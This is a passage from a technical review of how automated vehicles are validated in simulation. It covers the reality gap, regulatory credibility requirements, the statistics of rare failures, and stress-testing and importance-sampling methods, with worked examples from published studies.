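A small discrepancy between simulation and reality can change a test's result when the test is close to its limit. In the earlier example of firm braking from 20 m/s, the ego vehicle needed just over 43 m to stop, including a delay of 0.5 s. If the simulator leaves out 0.1 s of camera delay, the simulated vehicle needs just over 41 m. When the stopped car comes into view at 42 m, the vehicle stops in time in simulation but hits the car at 4 m/s in reality. If the car comes into view at 60 m, the missing delay doesn't change the result. A simulator that is good enough for one test can therefore be misleading in another, however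 realistic its images look.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend running matched simulated and real tests and publishing how often each combination of simulated and real verdicts occurs, including cases close to the pass mark. False confidence and false alarms should be counted separately, because a stricter pass mark in simulation reduces the first and increases the second. In the small-car study, full simulation gave false confidence in two of the six rows and a false alarm in one. Reporting only the overall agreement rate of 50% would have hidden the false confidence, which is the more dangerous error.

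The review covers peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out most of what companies do internally. Its counts reflect published research, not the quality of the simulators used in industry.

### When the same test gives different results

Repeating a simulated test may not give the same result. Programs that run in parallel can finish in a different order, traffic may behave randomly, and a generative simulator starts each image from random noise. NAVSIM v2 scores can change with the version of a common numerical library, which is one reason Cao and colleagues want results to come from their official server.

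This variation is separate from the reality gap but makes it harder to measure. If a system fails 30% of the time in a simulated scenario, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem. With ten runs, that chance falls to about 3%. Using the same random numbers each time makes a run repeatable, which helps engineers find bugs, but it hides the other possible outcomes.

Results also vary between real runs. The modular system failed four of eight on the hard course, so one real run and one simulated run could easily have had different outcomes even with a perfect simulator. It is more useful to compare failure rates over many runs of each. More simulated runs make the simulated rate more precise, but they do not correct a flaw that all the runs share. For example, a simulator that leaves out 0.1 s of camera delay will give the wrong result at 42 m however often the test is repeated.

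### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators accept simulated tests if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The UN's guidelines on assessing automated driving, known as NATM, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, the guidelines also recommend that manufacturers justify using a simulator for conditions outside those comparisons. For example, a company that has compared its simulator only with track tests on dry days would need to justify using it to test driving in rain at night.

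The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, contain similar principles. Under these rules, a simulator's credibility depends on its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Fitness for purpose depends on the claim the simulator is meant to support, so approval for one kind of test does not extend to every other kind.

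Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also combines virtual tests with physical checks. The simulated car may have idealised perception. If so, a good result can show that the car brakes correctly for an object it has detected, but not that its sensors would detect the object.

These frameworks leave open how large a difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for a given claim, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for measurable limits. They also advise keeping the data for checking a simulator separate from the data used to train it or the driving system. This separation matters more as simulators and driving systems begin to be built from the same models. For example, NVIDIA has also trained a driving model that started from OmniDreams. If a team tested that model inside OmniDreams, the two might share a blind spot that the test would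 not reveal.

An update to the driving software, the sensors or the simulator can make earlier comparisons obsolete. With a new lidar model, for example, a manufacturer needs new measurements for every claim that depends on lidar, but its evidence about the simulated brakes may still hold. To repeat only the affected comparisons, the manufacturer needs a record of which ones support each claim.

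## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Serious failures are hard to measure even with a perfect simulator, because a good system has few of them. A tester who only drives or runs random simulations needs an enormous number of hours or runs to get a meaningful result.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it drives for $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate at which such a clean record would have a probability below 5%. The limit is

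$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

To support a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, one of the failure-rate budgets discussed earlier, the vehicle must therefore drive about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about eight years to drive that long. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

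A vehicle that meets the target can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance ($e^{-1.5}$) of completing the 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) points out that such calculations assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A company that updates its software every month would not be testing the same system over all those miles.

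Simulations can run in parallel, but random simulation has a similar problem. If each of $N$ runs fails with probability $\mu$, the tester expects $N\mu$ failures, and for rare failures that count typically varies by about $\sqrt{N\mu}$. The relative standard error is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{N\mu}}{N\mu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

An error of 10% requires $N\mu = 100$. For a one-in-a-million failure, the tester must run 10⁸ simulations to collect those 100 failures. In the automated truck study described below, 2,000 runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take one machine 150 years.

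### Two different tasks

Testers can do much better by choosing the conditions than by leaving them to chance. They first need a disturbance model, which gives the probability of each disturbance, such as a position error or a missed detection. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals: finding any disturbances that cause a failure, finding the most likely of these, and estimating the probability that any failure occurs.

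An engineer needs only one example of a fault to fix it, but a company needs the total probability of all failures to show that it meets a failure-rate budget. A search that crashes the vehicle in 95% of its runs does not measure that total, because it picks disturbances in order to cause crashes. An unsuccessful search does not prove that the vehicle is safe either. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), search methods usually cover a limited part of the possible failures.

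### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. A learning program chooses a disturbance $a_t$ at each time step and receives a reward of $\log p(a_t)$, where $p$ is the probability of that disturbance in normal operation. It incurs a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. If the disturbances are independent, adding up the rewards gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence:

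$$\sum_t \log p(a_t) = \log \prod_t p(a_t)$$

Suppose two sequences of three disturbances each cause a crash. The first contains a severe disturbance with probability 0.001 and two ordinary ones with probability 0.5 each, so the whole sequence has probability 0.00025. The second contains three moderate disturbances with probability 0.05 each, so its probability is 0.000125. The program ranks the first sequence higher because it is twice as likely.

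*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a lidar perception system that detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted their paths. In a first experiment, every lidar point on one car had a 10% chance of disappearing, so each additional missing point made a sequence nine times less likely. The search found that removing 15 points in a single frame was enough to reverse the car's apparent heading, which led the system to predict that the car would drive in the opposite direction. An existing attack method for object detectors removed 112 points and hid the car completely.

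The researchers then added simulated rain to 123 nuScenes scenes recorded in clear weather. The rain model removed lidar points, added errors to distances and created reflections from drops in the air. Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m. Prediction failed if the end points of the system's five most confident predictions were all more than 15 m off. The table gives the share of scenes in which each search found a failure.

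| Simulated rain | Failures counted | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm/h | tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm/h | tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm/h | prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Adaptive stress testing doubled the number of failures found in heavy rain but had a smaller advantage in light rain. When tracking and prediction failures both counted, the searches found only tracking failures, because the system lost a vehicle before it could make a bad prediction about it. The attack method found even more failures, in 69.1% of scenes, but it did so by removing exactly the lidar points the detector relies on most, which real rain is unlikely to do. It removed 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with 0.04% for adaptive stress testing in heavy rain.

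These tests were open-loop, so they can identify rain that causes errors in the object list but can't show whether those errors would lead to a crash. In one scene, a car beside the stationary ego vehicle pulled straight ahead, but the system predicted that it would turn into the ego vehicle's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest that such an error could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, but they did not test this with a planner.

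### A commercial truck that random testing could not crash

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests on the planner of Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted that vehicle's reported position. Besides adaptive stress testing, they used a diffusion model, a type of model used in many image generators. They trained it repeatedly on the 30% of noise sequences that brought the truck closest to another vehicle.

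| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which supports only the conclusion that the collision probability is below 0.15% per run, by the same calculation as for road hours. Both searches found collisions. Each search also needed 1,000 training runs, which the table leaves out, but many collisions already appeared during training.

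Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion model, but they were much less plausible. Their log-probability was lower by almost 1,400, and a difference of one is a factor of 2.7 in probability. The noise sequences also resembled one another and included a drift to the right that was not needed to cause the collision. The noise in the diffusion model's collisions was about as likely as the noise in random runs. In five of the model's nine collisions, the truck could still have avoided the other vehicle by braking at 7 m/s² or less, so Warner and colleagues attribute these five to the planner.

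They set an upper limit on position errors, with a standard deviation of 2 m along the road for a vehicle 50 m away, rather than measuring the noise of a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That holds only if the errors are independent from one moment to the next. A sensor that always places vehicles 1 m too far ahead when they are 50 m away would stay well within the limit, but under the researchers' model, a long run of such errors in the same direction is extremely improbable.

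### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns deliberately provoked failures into an estimate of their true probability. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ under which failures are common, then gives each run a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,I_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the sequence of disturbances in run $i$, $p(\tau_i)$ is its probability in normal operation, and $q(\tau_i)$ is its probability in the test. The indicator $I_i$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

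Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 1% of frames, independently, and the vehicle crashes if the detector misses the car in three particular frames. The true probability of a crash is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester raises the miss probability to 50%, so that one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash gets the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$$

In 1,000 runs, the tester sees about 125 crashes. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the correct crash probability of 10⁻⁶. Getting the standard error down to 10% takes about 700 runs, while plain random simulation would need 10⁸.

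The estimate is correct on average only if the test distribution gives every possible failure some chance of occurring. Even then, the estimate will usually miss a kind of failure that almost never comes up in the test. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) demonstrate this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, but an established sampling method found only one of the two failures. Over ten trials, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so a tester who didn't know the true value would have mistaken their consistency for accuracy.

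The researchers' own method adjusts the disturbances to the current state of the system, for example by pushing the pendulum further in the direction it already leans. It found both kinds of fall, and its average error was 6% or less on all four test problems, which included a car at a crosswalk and two aircraft systems. The researchers estimated the true probabilities from 10 million random runs. Those estimates have a standard error of 4 to 7%, so the method's errors are about as small as the comparison can detect.

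### Missed detections and a braking car

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) uses importance sampling to estimate how often missed detections cause a crash. In the CARLA simulator, the ego vehicle drives at 70 km/h, 15 m behind another car. When the car in front brakes abruptly, the ego vehicle must detect it and make an emergency stop. A gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash. Each run lasts five seconds, with 20 camera frames per second.

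The researchers used a perception error model instead of simulating camera images. They fitted the model to a detector's results on 37,498 objects in real street images from the KITTI dataset. It gives the probability of detecting an object based on the object's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden.

A second neural network chose the detection probabilities for the test from the distance between the two cars. It started close to the error model and learned in ten stages of 100 runs each. After each stage, the program selected the runs that came closest to a crash and adjusted the network to make similar runs more common, giving more weight to runs that were likely under the error model. Another 100 runs then produced the estimate. The researchers compared this method with plain random simulation and with a sampler that detected the car in 50% of frames, whatever the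 distance.

| Method | Runs for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed 50% detection | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed 50% detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed sampler caused the most crashes but gave by far the worst estimates. It also missed the car in half of the frames where a miss made no difference, and each of these misses made the whole sequence less probable. Its typical crash was about 10⁶⁹ times less likely than one from the adaptive sampler. The adaptive sampler left detection almost unchanged while the cars were far enough apart, and made misses more likely only as they came dangerously close.

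The estimated crash probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run has a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. Nobody can check it by random simulation, because collecting 100 crashes would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs. Three ways of ranking how close a run came to a crash gave estimates between 2.0 and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Their agreement is some evidence that the sampling worked, but it doesn't test the error model, because all three used the same one.

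### What the weights inherit from the error model

The error model determines every weight, and a small mistake in it compounds with each frame. In the example with three frames, if the true miss probability is 2% instead of the modeled 1%, a crash is eight times as likely as estimated. If the crash required 20 misses in a row, it would be about a million times as likely.

Treating misses as independent when they come in long gaps causes an even larger error in the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses 1% of frames and causes a crash if it misses a car for 20 frames in a row. If misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰. If the detector still misses 1% of frames but each miss has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next frame, the probability is about one in 740. The error model in their braking experiment does not account for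 earlier misses, so the true probability of a crash could be many orders of magnitude higher than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The model also describes the detector only roughly. Given one object that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigned the found object a higher detection probability 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It cannot simulate detections of objects that aren't there, and it ignores weather, time of day and reflections from the road, which Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge affect real detectors.

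A tester can measure how much these assumptions matter without running new simulations. The outcome of each run depends on which frames the detector missed, and the probability of that sequence of misses affects only the run's weight. The tester can therefore reweight the same runs using a second error model, such as one with longer gaps or one fitted to an updated detector. If the two estimates differ a thousandfold, more runs will not help, and the team needs better data on the detector. If a few runs account for almost all the new weight, the tester has to run new simulations, because the old ones don't adequately cover the failures that are likely under the second model.

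### Training the detector on estimated risk

A team can also use estimated risk to improve the perception module. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) does this for a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can climb or descend to avoid them.

They first calculated a risk function $\rho(s, \epsilon)$, the expected cost of making the perception error $\epsilon$ in state $s$, given the controller and the errors likely to follow. For the aircraft, the cost was higher the smaller the vertical distance at the moment of passing. They then added this risk to the ordinary training loss $L$:

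$$L_R = L(s, \hat s) + \lambda\,\rho(s, \hat s - s)$$

where $\hat s$ is the perceived state and $\lambda$ (here not a failure rate) sets the importance of risk. The detector therefore pays more for an error that leads towards a collision than for an equally large harmless one.

They also changed the training images. Each state received the weight

$$w(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho(s, \epsilon) - \rho(s, 0)$$

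which is the extra risk of the worst error compared with no error. Suppose two aircraft are so close that the expected cost is 145 whether or not the camera detects the other aircraft. The weight is zero, because detection comes too late to help. If there is just enough time to climb, the cost might be 140 after a miss and 60 after a detection, for a weight of 80. The researchers generated more training images of such situations.

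They tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters in which the aircraft would come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally of each other if neither took action. Compared with ordinary training, the new choice of images reduced these near collisions by 33%, and combining it with the new loss reduced them by 37%. The new loss alone helped only slightly.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
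|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk-weighted images and loss | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The module scores, measured on 1,000 images with the other aircraft in random positions, barely changed. The detector became safer because it found aircraft when detection mattered, so a team that looked only at precision and recall would have had no reason to prefer it.

The encounters were simple, with both aircraft flying straight until one manoeuvred, and the training and test images came from the same flight simulator. The method also assumes that perception errors depend only on the current state, so it does not cover systems that track objects over time. In a separate pendulum experiment, performance fell when the risk function gave too much weight to the worst possible future errors, probably because almost every state then seemed bound to fail however accurate the perception was. Corso and colleagues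 stress that a system trained this way still needs separate safety testing.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

A search program exploits any weakness that leads to a failure, including weaknesses in the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system in three simulators, on the same 70 m road with three bends. The car left its lane in two simulators but not in the third.

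The researchers call a failure valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. When they searched for difficult roads in a single simulator, on average 47% of the failures were valid. When they ran every road in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which both agreed, the share rose to 70%.

Agreement between simulators helps engineers decide which failures to investigate first, but it does not prove that a failure is real. If all three simulators draw the road surface too cleanly, they can all produce the same false failure. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if only that simulator includes the effect that causes it. Discarding such failures saves engineers time but could hide a real fault.

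### Triggering conditions that nobody listed

All these methods vary conditions that someone has already put into the test, so they cannot reveal a "triggering condition" that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 uses this term for a circumstance that sets off dangerous behaviour. Low sun on a wet road is one if it makes a detector report a phantom car and the vehicle then brakes hard. The same sunlight may be harmless to a vehicle that relies on lidar.

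An estimate of failure probability covers only the conditions in the model. If the modelled conditions cause one failure every 10⁹ hours and a condition missing from the model causes one every 10⁵ hours, the vehicle fails about every 10⁵ hours. Running more simulations makes the estimate for the modelled conditions more precise, but the failure rate from the missing condition remains unknown.

Road data can reveal such conditions if engineers search for signs of trouble as well as for crashes. Useful signs include sudden braking, requests for remote help, disagreements between sensors, and objects that first appear in the object list at close range. A parked lorry that enters the list at 15 m must have been there earlier, so engineers can tell from the recording alone that the module missed it. They can then compare how often these events occur in different circumstances. If late detections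 are 20 times as frequent on wet roads with low sun as elsewhere, that combination is a candidate to reproduce in simulation or on a track.

The number of events that have occurred only once indicates how much remains undiscovered. In a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the probability that the next event will have a new cause is roughly

$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of events so far and $n_1$ the number of causes seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 200 perception failures and 18 causes have appeared only once, about 9% of future failures should have a cause that is not yet on the list. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in similar places and weather, so it does not carry over to a new city or the first winter.

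A small test fleet will miss most rare conditions. If a condition causes one failure in 100,000 hours, a fleet that drives 10,000 hours has about a 10% chance of encountering it. Once 1,000 vehicles are each driving ten hours a day, the condition will cause a failure about every ten days, but by then the public is exposed to it. Zoox's smoke recall followed this pattern, since the event in its chronology involved a vehicle already in service. Some conditions may still go unnoticed, because when the system misses an object in an empty lane, the data show no sudden braking or request for help.

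### Building rare scenarios from ordinary recordings

Once a team knows which situations it wants to test, it needs sensor data for them. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns uneventful recordings into near-collisions. The program reconstructs a nuScenes scene with Gaussian splatting and moves one of the recorded cars onto a path that meets the ego vehicle's. It also calculates a swerve or a stop that would avoid the collision. A second program repairs visible flaws in the new camera images.

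The researchers tried to create 1,060 scenarios from 53 recordings, and 979 had a physically possible collision path. They selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 of those passed checks of the geometry and the images. Reconstructing a recording took about an hour, but each additional scenario from it took less than three minutes.

One of the checks makes the scenarios less useful for testing perception. The program runs a detector on the finished images to check that the inserted car remains visible to the system under test. This removes scenes with badly drawn cars, but it can also remove scenes in which the detector would have missed a real car. The remaining scenarios mainly test how the system responds to a car it can detect.

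The researchers used 100 of the scenarios to retrain two end-to-end driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD, then tested both in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark with a different image generator. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but the researchers chose the stage of its training with the best closed-loop result, which may exaggerate the improvement. UniAD's collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although in open-loop tests its average distance from the correct path after three seconds had dropped from 16.8 m to 2.0 m.

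*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also adds a hostile vehicle to reconstructed scenes, and its search checks that the ego vehicle can still avoid it. Without this check, a search can produce crashes that no driver could have prevented, which reveal nothing about the system. Retraining three end-to-end systems on the scenarios reduced their open-loop collision rates by 8.6 to 12.5%, compared with retraining on images of the original scenes.

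Dangerous manoeuvres take vehicles far from their recorded paths, where reconstructed images get worse. *OmniSCS* (2026) presents a method that aims to preserve image quality there and can render large scenes at 13 frames per second on an ordinary high-end graphics card.

The collision rates in these studies are not crash rates for real traffic. To calculate a crash rate, a tester would need the probability of each scenario on the road, and a program that places a car on a collision course does not provide that probability.

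### Have the failures occurred on real vehicles?

There is little evidence so far that the rare failures found by these searches also happen on real vehicles. Theocharous and colleagues tested only in simulation, and Warner and colleagues describe the gap between their simulated truck and a real one as unexplored. Studies cited in a review by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that only some simulated failures also occur on a physical vehicle.

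The closest match comes from the small-car experiments described earlier, in which mixed reality reproduced the number of real failures on an indoor track. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports limited tests on a physical vehicle in which perception worsened as simulation had predicted. These tests support the simulated perception results but did not reproduce a simulated crash.

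The software can also change between development and installation in the vehicle. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports one practitioner's warning that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. The development version and the installed version may therefore have different failures.

A team testing the truck could investigate the failure and its probability separately. Warner and colleagues condensed 300 simulated collisions into three typical patterns of noise, which caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. The team could feed these patterns into the planner of a real truck on a test track, with a soft dummy in place of the other vehicle, to see whether the truck would hit it. To estimate how often that would happen in traffic, the team would also have to measure how often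 the truck's sensors produce such noise, by comparing its object lists with accurate reference positions.
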